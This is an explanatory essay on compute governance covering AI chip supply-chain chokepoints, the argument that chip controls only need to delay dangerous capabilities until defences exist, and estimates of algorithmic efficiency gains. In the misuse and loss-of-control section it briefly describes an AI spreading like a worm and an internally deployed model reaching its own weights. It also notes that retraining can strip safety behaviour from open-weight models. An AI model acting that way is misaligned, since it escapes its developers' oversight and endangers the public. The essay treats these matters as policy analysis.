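# Compute Chokepoints as a Temporary Bridge to Defensive Technologies

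## Chips, factories and what compute control can hold back

Compute governance means controlling computing hardware to influence who builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how quickly. Governments already do this by subsidising chip factories, restricting exports of the most powerful chips, and attaching legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They can do so because the AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them also controls the stages that follow.

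According to the bridge argument, compute control has to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands only until defences are ready. These defences include research on keeping AI systems under human control, software that is harder to break into, and better protection against engineered disease. Judging the argument requires knowing what the chips do, who makes them, and which dangers a shortage of chips can delay.

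### Training a model and running it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms.

A model gets its abilities through training. A developer starts with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A cluster of chips then processes huge amounts of text, images or other data, adjusting the weights step by step to improve the network's predictions. Training can occupy thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, and it produces a file containing the finished weights. Running the model, or inference, means giving it a question and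 computing an answer without changing the weights. Because popular models serve millions of people, inference in total already used more of the world's AI compute than training did. But running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, perhaps a few dozen, as Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. An actor who could never afford to train a leading model may therefore have enough chips to run one that somebody else has trained.

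Models improve with unusual regularity as training compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A model's prediction error L falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the training compute and α is a small positive constant, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same percentage. Developers responded by spending more on compute. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and larger clusters made up the difference. Scaling laws predict average error, but a particular skill can still appear suddenly, or earlier or later than expected, so a ceiling on compute only roughly limits any one dangerous ability.

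### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but most of them own no chip factory. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for about half of the units sold by the end of 2025 and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from the usual manufacturers, made roughly 6% of the chips sold in 2025.

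To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the circuit pattern onto it, etches away the excess material, and repeats this for each layer. The process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. The finest layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The supply chain is narrowest at this step. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the Dutch company as "currently the world's only manufacturer of EUV lithography systems".

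ASML's machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65% in mid-2024, according to the market analysis firm Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5%. For the second quarter of 2026, the market researcher TrendForce's estimate of TSMC's share, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), was within a percentage point of Counterpoint's. Both firms count contract chipmaking of every kind, including older and simpler chips, so their figures understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the advanced processes that AI chips need at about 90%, although that figure is a model assumption, not a measurement.

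In the finished product, the processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. This large shift matters little for compute control, because the same three firms still share the market and all three are based in South Korea or the United States. The Chinese memory maker CXMT does not appear in the HBM figures, but its share of ordinary memory chips rose from 4% to 10% over the same year.

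TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes the world's capacity for this as "essentially controlled by TSMC". Packaging and memory were also what limited production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Neither the designers nor TSMC publish the volumes, so the estimate relies on company revenues and analysts' figures, but plausible errors would not close so wide a gap. A government that wanted to cut AI chip output would therefore get quicker results by withholding memory or packaging than by withholding processor wafers, because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

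Unlike a chokepoint, which lasts until a new supplier appears, a shortage of this kind eases as capacity grows. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later.

Finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is a little more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there.

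The companies that use AI hardware often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A regulator who watched only these developers would miss much of the world's AI hardware.

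### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. The supply chain described above is the evidence for concentration. The other three properties relate to chips being physical objects, and each applies less fully in practice than in theory.

Large clusters are detectable because of their size and heat. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. Satellite images can reveal the building but not what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres run ordinary business software. A government therefore needs reports from the operators to learn who is training what, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

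Chips are excludable, meaning that the person holding a chip can stop others from using it, even by unplugging it. They are also rivalrous, because capacity occupied by one user's job is unavailable to anyone else. Both properties hold for a chip in a known building with a law-abiding owner, but they hold less well across a world market that had absorbed roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by then smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Announcing a restriction in advance also weakens it, by giving buyers time to stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, an unusually large share of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about 38%, went to buyers outside the four big American chip designers, which Epoch AI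 finds consistent with reports of Chinese companies stockpiling ahead of US controls.

Unlike talent, chips are quantifiable. An inspector can count them, look up their operations per second, memory and connection speeds, and work out from these figures whether a cluster could complete a given training run. The figures measure only the effort that goes into training. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes as better methods get more out of the same hardware.

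Algorithms have almost none of these properties. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for free and use it without depriving anyone else of it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Companies can keep their training methods secret for a while, but staff change jobs and hackers can steal files.

Model weights are a more awkward case because the developer controls them at first, but only as long as they stay on its own servers. Only tens of organisations work at the frontier, so Sastry and colleagues rate finished models high on concentration of supply. They rate them low on detectability because a copy is a file that runs on modest hardware almost anywhere.

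Some developers deliberately give up that control by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without permission. No company can withdraw such a model afterwards. Light retraining on new examples takes little compute and can remove safety behaviour that the developer built in. Someone who steals a model's weights can do much the same things with them. In either case, chip controls can still limit use at very large scale, which takes many chips, but they no longer determine who has the capability in the first place.

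### Seeing, denying and delaying

People who favour compute control want different things from it, and the evidence that would show it working differs accordingly.

Reporting rules help governments see who has large amounts of compute and what they do with it, as would a registry of AI chips or a requirement that cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Such measures don't stop anyone from training a model, but without them a government can hardly tell whether its other controls are working.

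Others want to deny compute to a particular actor, such as a hostile state or a company that ignores safety law. Export bans do this at the border. Sastry and colleagues also discuss mechanisms in the hardware, such as physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, or chips that run a risky job only if several parties consent. Denial is very hard to sustain, because it fails if the target builds its own supply chain, smuggles enough chips, or learns to do the same work with fewer.

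The bridge argument requires only delay, which is easier to achieve than denial. Suppose that controls keep some group from training a certain kind of model in 2027, but the group manages it by 2031 on cheaper chips with better algorithms. The policy has failed to deny the group that model, but it has delayed the group by four years. The value of that delay depends on what others did in the meantime.

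Some historical evidence suggests that compute affects the order in which actors obtain a capability. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI built in 2020, either had a lot of compute themselves or had large grants from others that did. But this is a single case, and it predates October 2022, when the US expanded export controls that had targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies to cover advanced AI chips broadly. It therefore gives little idea of how many months or years such a restriction would delay other actors.

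### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that people employ an AI system to do harm, such as designing a new pathogen or writing malicious software that spreads across the internet. The actors to worry about are numerous and mostly far poorer than the leading AI companies, so they get a capability only after it has become cheap or someone has released or leaked the weights. The bridge argument fits this danger well. A few well-supervised companies have the capability first, defenders use the interval to patch software or stock vaccines, and the capability does less damage by the time it is common. Open-weight release is the weak point, because it can end the interval within hours by giving the capability to everyone with enough hardware to run the model.

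Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, in ways that people cannot reliably stop. Sastry and colleagues describe a model that spreads through networks like a computer worm. They add that the danger may be worse when a company uses a model only internally, because it could then more easily reach private code and even its own weights. Loss of control is therefore most likely to happen first inside the organisations with the most compute, and keeping chips from small groups or foreign rivals does not directly prevent that.

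Compute control can still help in either of two ways. It can slow the leading developers directly, which requires limits on companies that most governments would rather encourage. Or it can hold back their rivals, which gives the leaders room to slow down and work on alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The second approach works only if the leading companies choose to use their longer lead for caution, and chip controls cannot ensure that they will.

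## The argument that compute control needs to hold only for a time

Because the bridge argument asks only for delay, its supporters can accept that chip controls will eventually fail. Their reasoning needs six premises:

1. A dangerous capability first appears in models that only a few organisations have the compute to train.
2. Somebody notices the danger before the capability spreads.
3. Reproducing the capability gets cheaper over time, so other actors will eventually have it.
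4. Controls on compute postpone that date for at least some of those actors.
5. Defences that would make the capability much less harmful are possible, and building them takes a finite time.
6. People use the postponement to build them.

If all six hold, governments can relax the controls once the defences are in place. The sixth premise often goes unstated.

Some dangerous models may take too little compute to train for controls to hold even temporarily. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, as Sastry and colleagues point out. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, but many laboratories could already afford to train a dangerous biological model of the same size. For this reason, Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data a thousand times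 lower than its general one.

### The window and the lead time

Since the premises can hold for one threat and fail for another, each case needs its own check. Let W be the window, the time between the first warning of a dangerous capability and the date a given kind of actor can obtain it despite compute control. Let D be the lead time of the defence, counted from the same warning until enough of the defence is in place. The bridge holds if

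W ≥ D.

Let W₀ be the window without compute control and Δ the delay that control adds, so that W = W₀ + Δ. The control changes the outcome only if W₀ < D ≤ W₀ + Δ. Otherwise, the defence is either ready in time without the control (D ≤ W₀) or too late even with it (D > W₀ + Δ).

In the invented cases below, the warning comes at the start of 2027. A criminal group would get the capability in 2029, but compute control delays that until 2031.

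| Invented threat | W₀ | W with control | D | Effect of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on phones that the maker updates remotely | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | None: the defence is ready in 2028 either way |
| Attacks on hospital networks | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years | The defence is ready a year before the group, instead of a year after |
| Attacks on old power-grid equipment | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | The group is still six years ahead of the defence, instead of eight |

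The answer also depends on the actor, because a control that protects hospitals from the criminals can still fail to protect them from a state. Suppose that a hostile state has stockpiled chips, and the same control delays it by only six months. The defence takes three years, so the state has two and a half years to attack hospitals before the defence is ready.

A strict threshold is a slight exaggeration. Securing half the hospitals in time is better than securing none, and two years without attacks on the power grid have value in themselves. But the benefit to the grid lasts only as long as the control does, so it is also a reason to keep the control permanently.

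### Versions of the argument

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made an early version of this argument in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He estimated that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. A regulator could reach most of them through the cloud companies, which can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas exported chips are hard to recall. Heim didn't expect this situation to last, because the cost of training a model to a given performance falls over time (the access effect).

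Heim was vague about the length of the delay. He said compute control "buys us a couple of more years", and he also mentioned 10, 20 and 30 years without making clear what those numbers referred to. The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview gives "a decade or two" before a home computer could do training that required a supercomputer at the time of the interview. That range is too wide to compare with the lead time of any particular defence. He was clearer about stopping access forever, which he called a very high burden for any policy to meet. He expected defenders to rely later on having better AI than attackers.

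Sastry and colleagues, including Heim, also propose a way to use the time that compute controls provide. They expect progress in hardware and algorithms to erode many of these controls, bringing more capabilities, including risky ones, within reach of "ungovernable" compute, meaning hardware that is too common to regulate without doing more harm than good. Controls can therefore influence when a capability spreads but not whether it does. In the meantime, they want governments to practise differential technological development, which means getting protective technologies built before the dangerous ones they protect against. A government could, for example, give cheap computing time to teams working on cybersecurity or vaccines. Control over compute would then provide some of the resources for building defences, as well as the time.

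*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, gives the fullest account of how to use the time that compute control provides. Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Her case depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target follows the best models as they improve, as when a government wants to know who is closest to building human-level AI. Chips remain useful for this because the best models need ever larger clusters. A fixed-capability target is tied to one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Misuse is a problem of this kind, and the level of ability it requires soon becomes cheap to reach, however expensive it is at first.

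Toner uses uranium to explain the difference. If the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon and the degree of enrichment kept falling, inspectors could at first watch the large stocks and the advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but Toner thinks AI is developing this way. She writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

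Her estimate is for running a model, not training one, so the date of misuse depends mostly on when developers release their weights, and chip controls can do little to change it. Toner says export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. To delay misuse, she relies mainly on the existing practice of keeping new models private, with open equivalents following months or years later.

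Toner also wants to lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. A warning that comes a year sooner adds as much to W as a year's delay, and it restricts nobody. In 2025 she judged that the warning had already come for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was close to giving such help. On that view, the window for this threat opened in 2025, and preparations should have started then. Her examples of preparations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not a specialist in either field, and many of them don't involve AI.

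She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or somebody could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

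In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes compute controls to address the risk of losing control of AI. "D/acc" is his name for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. AI safety researchers had objected that this would take decades, while human-level AI might be three years away. In reply, he first proposes legal liability for harm done by AI. If that were too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

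Manufacturers would put a secure module into every industrial-scale AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. If any body refused to sign, every industrial-scale AI chip would stop within about a week, while laptops and other consumer devices would keep working.

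The module does nothing until a crisis, so it would barely affect ordinary AI development. In a crisis it would stop the leading developers along with everyone else, which export controls don't do. No army or favoured company could get an exemption, but neither could defenders, such as a laboratory using AI to design a vaccine, which would lose most of its computing power just when the vaccine was needed. Manufacturers would also have to start installing the module years ahead, because the AI chips already in use don't have it. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, though he gives no data for the five-year figure.

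### Lasting control, or none

Other writers reject the idea of a bridge for opposite reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Under this policy, which they call compute security, sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient. Sales to trusted buyers would be exempt if the buyers reported every resale or move. Inspectors would check these records against what they found on site, with the help of tamper-evident cameras. Updated firmware could estimate a chip's position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable it in the wrong country. These controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. For rival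 great powers, the paper relies on deterrence instead.

They doubt that defences can catch up. An engineered virus spreads while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, sometimes decades. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite heavy spending. If D, the time needed to build a defence, is longer than any delay compute control could provide, temporary control ends before the defence exists, and the remaining options are lasting control or accepting the danger.

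Toner's essay replies directly to this paper, which she reads as arguing that governments should block access indefinitely. The main text supports that reading, but according to an appendix, nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense against malicious use" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. The remaining disagreement is about how long defences take and how long chip controls can hold back a fixed capability.

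Toner has the better case on the second quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests, and conclude that export controls substantially limit rogue actors. The correlation is good evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't show that the same score will need the same compute five years later, as a lasting control on a fixed capability would require. On the first quantity, Hendrycks and colleagues' examples are a fair warning against optimism, and Toner concedes that changing infrastructure companies' security practices may be extremely difficult. She still thinks that if defences are slow to build, that is a reason to start early, because the controls will leak either way.

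Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, favour building defences without the restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk and argue that drastic interventions could make things much worse. Austin ML Journal Club's summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four groups of measures they propose: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political capacity that defences depend on, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps suited to a world where AI stays under human control. According to the same summary, they consider nonproliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive.

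Their confidence rests partly on their expectation of slow change. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades and describes preparations for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. If he is right, W₀ is already longer than D for most threats, and compute control adds burdens without changing the outcome. But misuse can come quickly even if the economy as a whole changes slowly. A criminal group with a capable model can start attacking a bank at once, even though the bank may need years to fit a new tool into its business.

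Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would still apply if AI moved quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Supporters of a bridge can reply that they want both. A chip control that fails two years early does far less damage if hospitals and power companies have been improving their security all along than if everyone has been relying on the control.

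### Whether people use the time

Buterin defends his proposed pause by claiming that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The ratio is rhetorical, but it also implies that if the world stayed complacent during a two-year pause, it would make only about as much progress as in one week of wartime effort.

The lead time D includes any delay before the work begins. In the invented hospital case, the work takes three years, and compute control lengthens the window from two years to four. Suppose the hospitals hear about the control, feel safer, and start two years later than they would have. D rises from three years to five, and the hospitals are ready a year after the criminals, as they would have been without the control. Successful controls make such a delay more likely, because they postpone the attacks that would have frightened people into acting.

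The unrepaired software that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is evidence that time alone is often not enough. In many cases a repair already exists, but operators don't install it because the plant can't stop running or because other equipment works only with the old version. Sometimes the software's maker has gone out of business and there is no repair. More time helps these operators only if somebody pays for replacements or spare capacity.

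Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments neglect resilience for political reasons. Resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which is slow, and politicians find it easier to justify acting against AI companies than asking the rest of society to change. A government that chooses chip controls for this reason is unlikely to make good use of the delay they create. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if governments neglect resilience, they may eventually be forced into nonproliferation anyway, in a more onerous and less effective form.

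The sixth premise is more likely to hold where work is already under way. A funded team developing a broad-spectrum antiviral drug will use an extra year without any new political decision, because it lacks research time. Where work has not begun, governments would have to create an incentive to start it. Sastry and colleagues discuss a compute reserve, a public body that would buy most of the newest AI chips and release them in stages, with a review perhaps every six months. The reserve could publish measures of safety and resilience that companies and governments must meet before the next release, which would give companies that want more chips a reason to help pay for defences. They add that society rarely gives policymakers so much power over the pace of a whole field, and they leave open whether it should. Buterin prefers an incentive that requires no control over chips. He would make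 the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give hospitals and power companies a financial reason to start repairs before any attack.

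## How efficiency gains shrink the compute a capability needs

Buterin's figure of five years from supercomputer to laptop and Heim's "decade or two" are both guesses at how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) break that cost into parts that researchers can measure.

Suppose that a developer spends i dollars on compute for a training run. The price-performance of the hardware, f_h, determines how many operations b the money buys:

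b = f_h(i).

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines the performance p that a model reaches with those operations, provided there is enough training data:

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a model's error in predicting the next word, not a capability such as finding flaws in software.

Both functions improve with time. If performance p stays fixed, the investment i needed to reach it falls, which is the access effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021. If i stays fixed, p rises. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and it benefits the richest developers as well as the poorest.

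In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz consider three actors with different budgets: a large developer, a smaller company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some dangerous capability X. After one round of efficiency gains the large developer can, after another the company can, and after a third the individual can too. By then the large developer has moved on, perhaps to a more dangerous capability Y. The "critical period" is their term for the interval before poorer groups can reproduce X. If somebody notices the danger as soon as X appears, the critical period is the window W₀.

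The large developer keeps its lead only while better performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. A voice control that recognises twenty commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. At such a performance ceiling, the performance effect stops helping the leader, but the access effect still helps everyone else, so they catch up.

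The example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and nobody uses a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and each one affects how long the window lasts.

### How fast the requirement falls

Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

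The lowest of the well-known figures comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That makes g about 2.7, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

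Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score s for each model. They then related the score to training compute C:

s = k ln C + b.

Here b stands for the quality of the training method, and k for how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of g = exp(Δb/k). Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so g is about 6.

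The weak point is k. Measuring it requires models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change g a lot. Llama 2 alone gives a g of about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means that algorithms did not improve at all.

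The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. It uses a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a mean that gives more weight to some scores, based on the author's judgement.

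The lines range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, because many of them depend on a handful of models. A simpler comparison gives some support to a high figure. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which would make progress look faster than it is. But the critic also thought 3-fold a year was too low. For the year to September 2026, the author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

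The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI counts post-training methods and the help that new models get from older ones, while Ho and colleagues exclude models trained on a larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues' main estimate describes how fast the best developers' methods improve, which is the right measure for forecasting the frontier. But the bridge argument concerns followers, who can learn from what the leaders have already done, so MIRI's measure is better for estimating the window, although its estimate is less reliable.

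In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later raised his estimate of g to around 10, including post-training, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. He also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could lower the paper's growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

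### A thousandfold fall

Suppose that a dangerous capability first takes C₀ = 10^26 operations to train, and that some group can manage C₁ = 10^23. The group has to wait until the requirement has fallen a thousandfold. If g stays constant, the wait in years is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(g).

With g = 3 this gives 6.9/1.1, or about 6.3 years.

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. A group with a constant budget that can buy new chips therefore narrows the gap by a factor of 1.5g each year. The last column below shows how much longer the group waits if a control cuts its compute to a tenth and its chips do not improve. That delay is ln(10)/ln(g), however much compute the capability needed at the start.

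| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Wait for a thousandfold fall | Wait if chips also improve 1.5-fold a year | Delay from a tenfold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 6.3 years | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 3.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |

The delay Δ that a chip control adds depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which the control does not directly affect. Limiting a group to its old chips, so that it misses the yearly hardware gain, adds about 1.7 years if g is 3 but only about two months if g is 60. To add two years, a government would have to cut the group's compute ninefold if g is 3 and 3,600-fold if g is 60. Modest smuggling would be enough to defeat a 3,600-fold cut.

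Legal thresholds have the same problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators must lower a compute threshold whenever a catastrophically dangerous model can be trained below it. With g at 6, a threshold of 10^26 operations that covers a given capability in 2027 would have to fall below 5 × 10^23 by 2030. The lower threshold would apply to many more developers, some using clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

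### What bends the curve

Treating g, the rate of efficiency gains, as constant is a simplification. The rate probably depends on the size of the training run, and a small group probably gains less from new methods than a large company does.

The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, removed its later improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data,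 the total efficiency gain for small models was less than a factor of 100.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a loose error target and about 29 times more efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over ten years.

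If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the table understates how long poor groups would have to wait. New methods help less in smaller runs, and each one applies to a smaller run than the last because the compute requirement has already fallen. The last tenfold fall would therefore take longer than the first. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the frontier. They also stopped at 2023 and did not test data or post-training. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew.

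Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size made the model about 3.5 times more efficient, while the transformer's advantage at large scale is 10-fold to 50-fold or more. He infers that chip controls slow the discovery of the most valuable methods, because researchers need large experiments to see that these methods work. The Chinese company DeepSeek complicates this inference. Export controls had limited its access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on faster chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek had less compute than the leading companies, but it still had enough to use methods that work best in large runs, which a group with a few dozen chips would not have.

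A long restriction might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as there is compute to exploit them, so progress stalls when compute stops growing. The paper adds that researchers under a lasting limit might turn to methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do. Such methods would help a small group most.

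Secrecy also slows followers. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Even if such methods leak or another laboratory has the same idea, the follower's f_a can lag well behind the leader's. Estimates of g may miss some of this lag because they leave out many proprietary models whose training compute is not known and cannot be guessed.

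In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gets part of its ability from compute that somebody else has already paid for. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Most estimates of efficiency gains count only the small model's own training run, so they show distillation as a large gain. The follower does need less compute, but it also needs access to a stronger model, and distillation alone can't produce a capability that no model yet has. A company that restricts bulk use of its model's outputs may therefore delay some followers more than a cut in their chips would. Nobody can impose that restriction once the developer has released the model's weights.

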